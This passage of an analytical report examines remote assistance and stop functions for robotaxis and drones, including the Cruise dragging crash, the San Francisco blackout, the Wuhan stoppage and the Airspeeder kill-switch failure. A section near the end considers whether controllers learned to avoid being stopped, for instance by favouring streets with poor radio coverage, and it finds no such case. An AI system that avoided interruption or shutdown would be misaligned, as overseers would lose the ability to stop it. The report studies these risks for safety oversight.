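*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that if nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

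### Tesla's remote control and Waymo's 2 mph prompt

Tesla is the only one of the seven whose remote staff can drive its cars. According to Tesla's letter, operators first try lesser commands, such as nudging the car forwards or backwards, restarting its systems or changing its destination. If these fail and the automated driving system grants access, an operator may take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct control can begin only when the car is stationary.

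The low speed limit makes this design fairly cautious, and the design lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. But the override works only if the system allows it, and that system may have failed. Tesla did not disclose its delays, so an outsider cannot work out how far a car would travel before it responded to the operator.

To get a stopped car off a fast road, one of Waymo's American specialists can prompt it to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

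People other than remote staff may also be watching the cars. Futurism cites a report by the news site Electrek that in January 2026 Tesla appeared to have people following its robotaxis in other cars, after Elon Musk had announced rides without a safety monitor on board. A count of remote sessions would leave out anything those people did.

### Why no company says how often its cars need help

All seven declined to give the frequency of remote assistance, for somewhat different reasons.

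- Waymo called it a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also said that the raw number is not material, because a car may ask even when it can confidently proceed, and the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before a person answers.
- Tesla also cited trade secrets.
- May Mobility said that its rate changes constantly and that companies do not measure it in the same way, so the numbers could mislead.
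- Nuro said that details could compromise security and privacy or reveal confidential information.
- Aurora said only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures.
- Motional and Zoox described how their staff help but gave no rate.

Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This change in the mix may reflect a large improvement, but the percentages don't show how the number of interactions changed. If Motional had 100 interactions a day in 2022 and has 1,000 now, those about obstacles would have fallen only from 90 a day to 60, while all others would have risen from 10 to 940.

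Markey replies that people who share the road with these cars should know how much the cars depend on human help. In comments quoted by Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, says she believes companies hide the rate because it would show how far away truly autonomous vehicles are. She is inferring their motives, though, and a company with a very low rate might also keep it from competitors.

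May Mobility's objection is a good one, and the same problem ruined the disengagement reports. A regulator could fix it by writing a common definition. Waymo's point about requests that resolve themselves is also fair, but Markey already allowed for it by asking what share of sessions changed the car's plan. Trade secrecy is the hardest objection to dismiss, but it is a better reason to delay publication or report confidentially to a regulator than to tell nobody.

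Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements.

Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on how often its assistants answer requests. With 70 people on duty at all times, they work 11,760 hours a week. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer at most about 1.4 million a week. Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week, so the limit is about 3.5 requests per ride, or one every 2.8 miles. The true rate is probably far lower, since nobody works without a pause, but the public record does not show how much lower.

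Comparable figures for Chinese robotaxi fleets and drone deliveries do not seem to be public. Waymo claims in its letter that some Chinese companies use remote driving, but it gives no numbers. China's staffing ratio and drone companies' delivery counts do not measure how often a person steps in.

### How many assistants a fleet needs on average

The companies withhold the request rate, so the rates and durations below are assumptions. Only the figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 staff come from Waymo, and the calculation assumes every vehicle is on the road at once. It uses the same method as the earlier calculation for 1,000 cars. If each vehicle sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds (1/120 of an hour), an average of 3,000 × 1/120 = 25 staff are busy.

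Twenty-five staff would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly, but a few more would greatly reduce waiting if the cars' requests are independent of each other. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 23 seconds with 26 staff, about 1.5 seconds with 30, and almost none with 70.

If each car instead sends a request every ten minutes, 300 requests arrive each minute, enough to keep 150 staff busy. 70 people can answer only 140 a minute, so at first the queue grows by 160 cars every minute.

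The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Suppose a car cannot move until it gets an answer and then drives for ten minutes before it asks again. The staff release 140 cars a minute, so about 1,400 are driving at any time and 70 are receiving help. The other 1,530, about half the fleet, stand still for roughly 11 minutes each. Real cars would wait less if most of them find their own answer, as Waymo says they do.

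### When many cars ask at once

Waymo tracks requests for help by city and time of day, and projects trips and mileage, to decide how many staff it needs. This works for ordinary variation, but staff run short when one cause triggers requests from many cars at once, such as a flooded road, a software fault, or a power cut that turns off traffic lights, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

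Even a weak connection between cars matters in a large fleet. Let n be the number of cars, p the chance that a given car asks in a given minute, and ρ the correlation between any two cars, which is 0 if they ask independently and 1 if they always ask together. The variance of the number of requests per minute is then

n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, the average is 50 requests a minute. If ρ is 0, the standard deviation, or typical swing around that average, is 7. A minute with more than 140 requests, the most that 70 staff can handle, would practically never happen.

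If the correlation between cars' requests, ρ, is 0.01, then when one car requests help, the chance that another given car does so in the same minute rises only from 1.7% to about 2.7%. But the standard deviation of requests per minute rises from 7 to 39. If the requests followed a normal curve, demand would exceed the staff's capacity in about one minute in a hundred, and those minutes would probably be clustered in a few hours.

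Correlation between cars causes more trouble as a fleet grows. If cars need help independently, doubling the fleet increases the swings in demand for help by only about 40%, so a large company needs proportionally fewer spare staff than a small one. But with a correlation (ρ) of 0.01, doubling the fleet nearly doubles the swings, and the large company loses most of that advantage.

In a real emergency, each request may also take longer, and the same car may send another at the next junction. Suppose 1,000 cars are in an area where the traffic lights have failed, and all 70 staff attend to them.

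| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Each car asks once and needs 30 seconds | The staff finish in about 7 minutes |
| Each car asks once and needs 3 minutes | The staff finish in about 43 minutes |
| Each car needs 3 minutes, then drives for 2 minutes before it asks again | About 50 cars are moving at any time and the staff never catch up |

In the last case, doubling the staff to 140 would raise the number of moving cars only to about 90. A company would gain far more by enabling its cars to cross junctions with failed traffic lights without human help, but then no person would check whether the junction was clear.

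Companies have some other defences. Waymo can transfer work among its four sites, which helps if one site loses power but not if all four are busy. Zoox's letter describes a better precaution. The company monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, calls in more or makes fewer robotaxis available. That should work when demand builds up over an hour, but it may not help if the lights fail within a minute, because the cars are already on the street, many with passengers.

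### Late help and missing requests

Slow responses may not be apparent from a record of requests and answers. Waymo says that its cars usually resolve a request before anyone answers. This may mean that the cars rarely need help, or that help often arrives after they have had to decide. A car that guesses wrongly while it waits would also count as having resolved its request.

Some of the companies' logs could separate these cases. All seven say they log or record remote sessions in some form. A useful report would give the time of each request and each answer, what the car did in between, and whether it followed the advice. Regulators could start with the slowest 1% of answers, because an average of a few seconds can include waits of several minutes.

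Markey also asked about crashes and near-misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none, Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. Federal investigators have found a case in which a Waymo car acted on wrong information from a remote assistant, so the cars do not always reject unsafe advice, despite the companies' assurances.

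Records of requests for help also omit mistakes that the car does not recognise, as when the Waymo taxi lost sight of a police officer. Such a mistake may later lead to hard braking or a collision, or it may go unrecorded if other drivers get out of the way. To estimate how often cars make such mistakes, a company would have to review a random sample of trips in which the car never asked for help.

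## Investigations of incidents in which stopping failed or did harm

Incident investigations sometimes show what happened during a particular stop, which fleet statistics rarely do. Two unusually detailed investigations concern a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco and a 95 kg demonstration drone in southern England. Accounts of two mass stoppages of robotaxis are less detailed because they rely mostly on statements by companies, police and passengers.

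### The car that stopped and then dragged a pedestrian

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi ran over the woman, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

Cruise commissioned reports on the crash from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering firm, Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both reports.

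| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | The woman enters the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet (6.5 m) ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect and receive video and sound |
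| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a fault mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Nobody was in the car or supervising it continuously. Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected while the car was dragging the woman, roughly four seconds before it stopped by itself. Supervisors in the Coventry experiment took 13 seconds on average to respond, so a remote stop command would probably have arrived too late.

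The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. An error in the car's map also contributed. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

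Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote assistants before moving. Waiting 13 seconds would have briefly blocked one lane, and the woman would not have been dragged. He accepts that clearing a lane quickly is generally desirable, and suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to automate the pullover.

The crash also supports the draft UN rule that keeps a car in place after a collision. Much of the carmakers' objection would disappear if a remote assistant could also release the car after checking its cameras. But the assistant would need to see under the car, where the Cruise car's sensors had blind spots.

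#### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman reads the same report less favourably. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

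Koopman believes that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. A driver who started reacting at the moment of impact would have had 1.8 seconds to press the brake before the car moved off. That is a short time, but someone already watching the road could do it.

#### What Cruise and its regulators did next

A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called them. When firefighters and police arrived, they used the car's voice link to ask the remote assistants to keep it still, and this worked.

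Cruise's remote assistants had seen and heard the woman go under the car, but the company first classified the event as a minor collision. No internal message clearly described the dragging until more than six hours later. Cruise kept its fleet running, and its chief executive justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare event.

According to Cruise, the California DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff.

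Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the law firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent also excluded safety engineering from their investigations. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. The findings unfavorable to Cruise are therefore probably the most reliable, including Exponent's admission that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

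### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025).

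Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo acknowledges that late answers sometimes added to the congestion.

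The individual Waymo cars stopped as designed. A car that needed confirmation waited for a person, which is sensible for a single car on a quiet street. Reuters reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) that the company had set up this confirmation process when its fleet was much smaller and had not yet adapted it.

Waymo could also give the whole fleet an order. It eventually told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The decision may not have been entirely Waymo's. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned one of the company's chief executives to ask for the cars' immediate removal after hearing that they were obstructing emergency vehicles, according to The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025). A mayor's phone call is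 a poor way to control a fleet, but California's deadlines for answering emergency calls and relaying geofencing orders did not yet apply.

Waymo responded with a software update that alerts cars to regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also means fewer human checks. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can handle dark junctions, but Waymo did not publish how many involved a remote assistant or led to a near-miss.

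Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman told Reuters that once robotaxi fleets pass a certain size, companies should need further permission, which would require showing that they can cope with large-scale failures. Koopman said an earthquake would have been a problem. An earthquake might also disable the mobile network, and then a car's request would not reach the remote staff, however many there were.

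### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and went out with company staff to deal with the cars, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars stopped without pulling over, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Gioino (2026) writes in Fortune that the stoppage trapped passengers for up to two hours.

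One passenger's screen showed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff should arrive in five minutes. Nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone, according to The Republic. The doors opened normally, but a traffic police officer said some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online.

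Police reported no injuries. The Next Web describes a video that appeared to show a highway collision caused by the stoppage, but the collision may not have hurt anyone.

The cause of the Wuhan stoppage was still unclear days later. Police called it a system malfunction. *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reported on 3 April that authorities were still investigating and that Apollo Go had not issued a formal response. According to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a recorded voice message in one car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was the more likely reason so many cars stopped together.

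If Zhu is right, the cars may have done what a cautious designer would want a single car to do if it lost its connection. With a hundred cars, the same response would have created a hundred obstructions at once and left the remote staff unable to clear them.

Under China's staffing ratio, 100 cars would have at least 34 remote safety officers. The two-hour waits suggest that having enough remote staff will not solve a mass failure if the cars cannot receive commands or will not restart. The passengers needed people who could physically reach the cars, but the ratio covers only remote staff.

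Gioino reports that Beijing responded with a suspension a few weeks later. ArenaEV's *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis* describes it as a freeze on new licences, perhaps until the end of May, that stopped companies from adding cars, entering new cities or starting new tests. ArenaEV is a car-enthusiast site, so the details are uncertain. Customer service told Jiemian that the Wuhan service had resumed, but ArenaEV later reported that Baidu had stopped it during the investigation. It may have restarted briefly and then closed again.

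### Emergency crews and cars they cannot move

Emergency crews sometimes need a driverless car to stay still, as they did while freeing the woman at the Cruise crash, and sometimes need it to get out of the way, as they did during the power cut. In both situations they depended on remote staff because there was no driver at the scene to talk to.

The second problem had occurred many times in San Francisco before the power cut. Koopman's paper describes tension between Cruise and the city over cars that interfered with emergency responders and blocked traffic. Cruise's fleet was halved in August 2023 after one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. That month, a line of stationary Cruise cars also clogged streets in the city's North Beach district.

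These earlier incidents may have made the later crash worse. If Koopman is right about why Cruise automated its pullover, complaints about stopped cars led the company to add a feature that moved the car too soon after the crash. Engineers can solve the first problem without causing the second by treating a road blocked after a collision differently from one blocked for no reason, since a car that has just hit something has a strong reason to stay where it is.

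An onboard control that responders could use without the network would help in all these situations, but California's rules still allow cars without one. Firefighters would need to know where to find it, and its location might vary by company, so the benefit would depend on companies agreeing on a standard design.

### The Airspeeder kill switch

On 4 July 2019, the Australian company Alauda Racing demonstrated its Airspeeder Mk II drone to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in Sussex. The three-metre quadcopter was a scaled-down prototype of a planned racing aircraft for human pilots. About 65 seconds after take-off, it stopped responding to its remote pilot. He told a colleague beside him, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect.

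The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report by Britain's air accident investigators, estimates that the drone hit the ground with 24,800 joules of energy. European rules prohibit drones in the open category from deliberately flying over uninvolved people if they can deliver more than 80 joules on impact.

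The investigators could not establish why the drone lost its link, though they thought radio interference or a fault in the onboard controls was likely. They also could not say exactly why the kill switch failed. The impact had torn a relay and a power lead from the kill switch's circuit board, and after they reattached the parts, the switch worked in every test.

#### How the switch worked

The kill switch had its own battery, radio frequency and transmitter, so it was nominally independent of the flight controls. To use it, a person typed a command into a laptop. The transmitter hung from the laptop by a USB cable. The command opened a relay on the drone, which cut power to the flight controller and stopped the motors.

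Four weaknesses undermined this arrangement:

- The radio link was one-way. If the drone had moved out of range or its receiver had failed, nobody would have known until they needed the switch.
- The relay stayed closed without power. A dead kill switch therefore left the drone flying normally, with no sign that its last safeguard had gone.
- The switch and the flight controller shared a box. Alauda had taken that box from another drone after a hard landing the day before, without inspecting it in detail.
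- The team had surveyed signal strength across the site only for the flight controls. It had checked the kill switch before take-off, but not at the distances where it might matter.

The drone's response to a lost link made these weaknesses much more dangerous. The software kept the motors at their last throttle setting and levelled the aircraft to give the pilot time to regain control. But the link failed as the drone was beginning to climb, so it kept climbing.

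The AAIB concluded that it would have been safer to wire the relay the other way, so that a failed kill switch cut the power, and to trigger the switch automatically when the link failed. Both changes would have dropped the drone onto an area that was supposed to be empty. The same wiring would be a bad choice over a busy street, because a loose wire in the safety system could bring down an otherwise working drone.

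#### A working switch might have been too slow

The permitted display area ended 45 metres before the edge of the safety buffer and 75 metres before the guests' viewing platform. At the permitted height of 20 metres and speed of 11 m/s, the drone would have travelled 22 metres forward as it fell. After the drone left this area, a person therefore had (45 − 22) / 11 = 2.1 seconds to trigger the switch for it to land inside the buffer, and 4.8 seconds for it to land short of the platform.

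Alauda's written procedure would have taken longer than that. The pilot was to repeat a code word over the radio, wait while spotters moved people away, try to reconnect, and only then order the kill. The actual flight left even less time, because the drone reached 25 m/s. At that speed it would have travelled 50 metres even with an instant response, and about 125 metres with a three-second delay. The longer distance would have taken it well past the platform if the drone had been flying in that direction.

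#### What changed after the accident

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had allowed the flight after reviewing the company's safety documents, without inspecting the drone or meeting the operator. Its staff had worried about the reliance on the kill switch. The documents promised a switch for every spotter, but the team had only one on the day. The AAIB made 15 recommendations, including that the CAA examine unfamiliar drones and watch a test flight before authorising them.

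Alauda withdrew the Mk II and introduced a formal safety management system, according to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document*. The CAA expanded its guidance on radio links, reaction times and safety systems. In 2021 the CAA told the AAIB that it was unlikely to accept another safety feature that needed a radio signal to trigger it, and that such systems should fail safe or activate when the link is lost.

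The AAIB had also asked the CAA to require operators to submit their radio surveys for review if a safety system depends on a radio link. The CAA instead advised operators to keep records, and the AAIB judged this response "Not Adequate". That judgment seems right, because the Airspeeder's survey had omitted the kill switch and an official who read it might have noticed the omission.

### Drones that flew on or fell

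The AAIB report briefly describes several other losses of control, including that of a 25 kg fixed-wing drone that flew away during a test in Latvia on 2 May 2020. It had enough fuel for 90 hours and, at about 70 km/h, could in theory have flown 6,300 km. Authorities closed the airspace around Riga's international airport while searchers looked for the drone, which they found in a tree 13 days later. A long-range drone that loses its link needs a stored instruction to end the flight, because it can stay in the air far longer than a multirotor like the Airspeeder, which runs out of power within minutes.

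In another case, the command may have reached the drone but relied on a function that was no longer available. A compass error put a DJI Matrice drone into manual mode, where it did not respond to the "return to home" command. By the time the pilot realised this, the drone was out of sight, and it drifted with the wind until it hit the roof of a house. The AAIB recommended that commercial operators practise flying manually in case the automated modes fail.

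A drone that falls as soon as it stops responding can be more dangerous to people underneath than one that flies away. In July 2020, a drone filming a fire in Shetland fell 150 feet immediately after it stopped responding and reportedly narrowly missed a paramedic.

None of these drones was part of a delivery fleet. The Airspeeder lacked the navigation and automatic return functions that delivery drones generally have, so its accident is weak evidence about how often delivery drones lose control. It is better evidence about kill switches, because any radio-triggered switch can fail unnoticed if nothing monitors the link.

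### Sorting the failures

Several incidents involved more than one kind of failure.

| Failure | Cases | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The command did not arrive or had no effect | Airspeeder, Matrice, probably the Latvian drone | Continuous checks of the stop link and a safe automatic response when it fails |
| The machine stopped in the wrong place or moved at the wrong moment | Cruise crash, Wuhan | Waiting for a person after a collision; a backup able to leave a fast lane |
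| Too many machines needed help at once | San Francisco power cut, Wuhan | Withdrawing cars early; fewer situations that need an answer |
| Nobody on the scene could move the machine | Wuhan, cars blocking emergency crews | An onboard control and recovery staff nearby |

The remedies partly conflict. The Cruise car would have done much less harm if it had stayed in its lane, as the Wuhan cars did, but on a Wuhan ring road, pulling over as the Cruise car did would probably have been safer for passengers. A fixed response to trouble will therefore be wrong some of the time, while an adaptive one depends on the car correctly recognising what has happened to it, which the Cruise car failed to do.

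Command failures have simpler remedies with fewer trade-offs. A two-way link would have warned the Airspeeder's crew that the kill switch was out of contact, and they could have landed while the flight controls still worked. The warning would not have helped if both links had failed together, so the drone would still have needed an automatic response.

### No controller that had learned to avoid interruption

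None of these investigations found a controller that had learned to avoid being stopped. The Airspeeder's flight controller followed its last command and kept itself level, and the AAIB traced the loss of control to a broken link. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars caused trouble by requesting human confirmation too often. Accounts from that spring did not give the cause of the Wuhan stoppage, but the cars there stopped and did not move again, so the incident does not show them avoiding a stop.

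The Cruise car used machine learning to predict how pedestrians would move, and those predictions led it to accelerate while the woman was still crossing its lane. But the reports attribute its second movement to a misclassified impact and a pullover function that engineers had designed. They do not suggest that earlier interruptions had trained the car to keep moving.

This is only weak evidence against learned avoidance in general. Investigators reconstruct one event, whereas a learned preference would usually appear as a small difference across thousands of trips, such as a tendency to choose streets with poor radio coverage. Such a preference might never cause a crash. To detect it, investigators would need a controlled comparison like the simulator test proposed earlier, and none of these inquiries included one.

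### Stops that nobody records

Case reports describe failures but don't show how often the same function worked. Suppose that in one year, three of one company's 300,000 stops failed, as did one of another company's 10,000. The first company would have more failures, but its failure rate would be one in 100,000, a tenth of the second company's rate of one in 10,000.

Design decisions can also be distorted if successful pullovers go unrecorded. Suppose that in 1,000 minor collisions, pulling over prevents four crashes with traffic from behind and drags one pedestrian. Investigators would write a long report about the pedestrian but have no record of the four prevented crashes. The dragging might still be bad enough to justify making cars wait, but a company could not judge this without estimating both numbers. Cruise's reports, at least as Koopman summarises them, do not give the number of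 earlier pullovers that went well.

Near-misses can be just as hard to detect. The Airspeeder flew at more than twice its permitted speed and partly inside the safety buffer, and investigators learned this only by analysing video after the crash. The AAIB notes that if the flight had ended normally, the CAA would not have known about any of these breaches. The untested kill switch would presumably have gone unnoticed too, and the team might have taken the flight as evidence that its safety arrangements worked.

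The AAIB tried to estimate how common uncontrolled flights are. A survey found that 26% of British drone owners had lost a drone and that 51% of the losses involved battery loss, poor signal or a technical failure. Applying these shares to 106,000 registered operators gives at least 13,800 drones lost for these reasons. The estimate shows that losses are common, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the survey did not count flights, or show how many of the pilots tried to stop their drones first.

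The people who witness a failure may also describe it inaccurately. Alauda's report to the CAA, filed 48 days after the accident, claimed that the team had chosen not to use the kill switch because the drone was above the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed that this was not what happened. If the AAIB had relied on that report, it would have recorded a cautious decision and missed that the switch had failed.

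Automatic records would reduce this problem. The Airspeeder had no flight recorder, which is one reason its loss of control remains unexplained. The AAIB recommended that authorised drones carry one, but the CAA only advises operators to consider doing so. A useful recorder for stop functions would log every stop command, including routine ones, how long each took to work, and where the machine came to rest.
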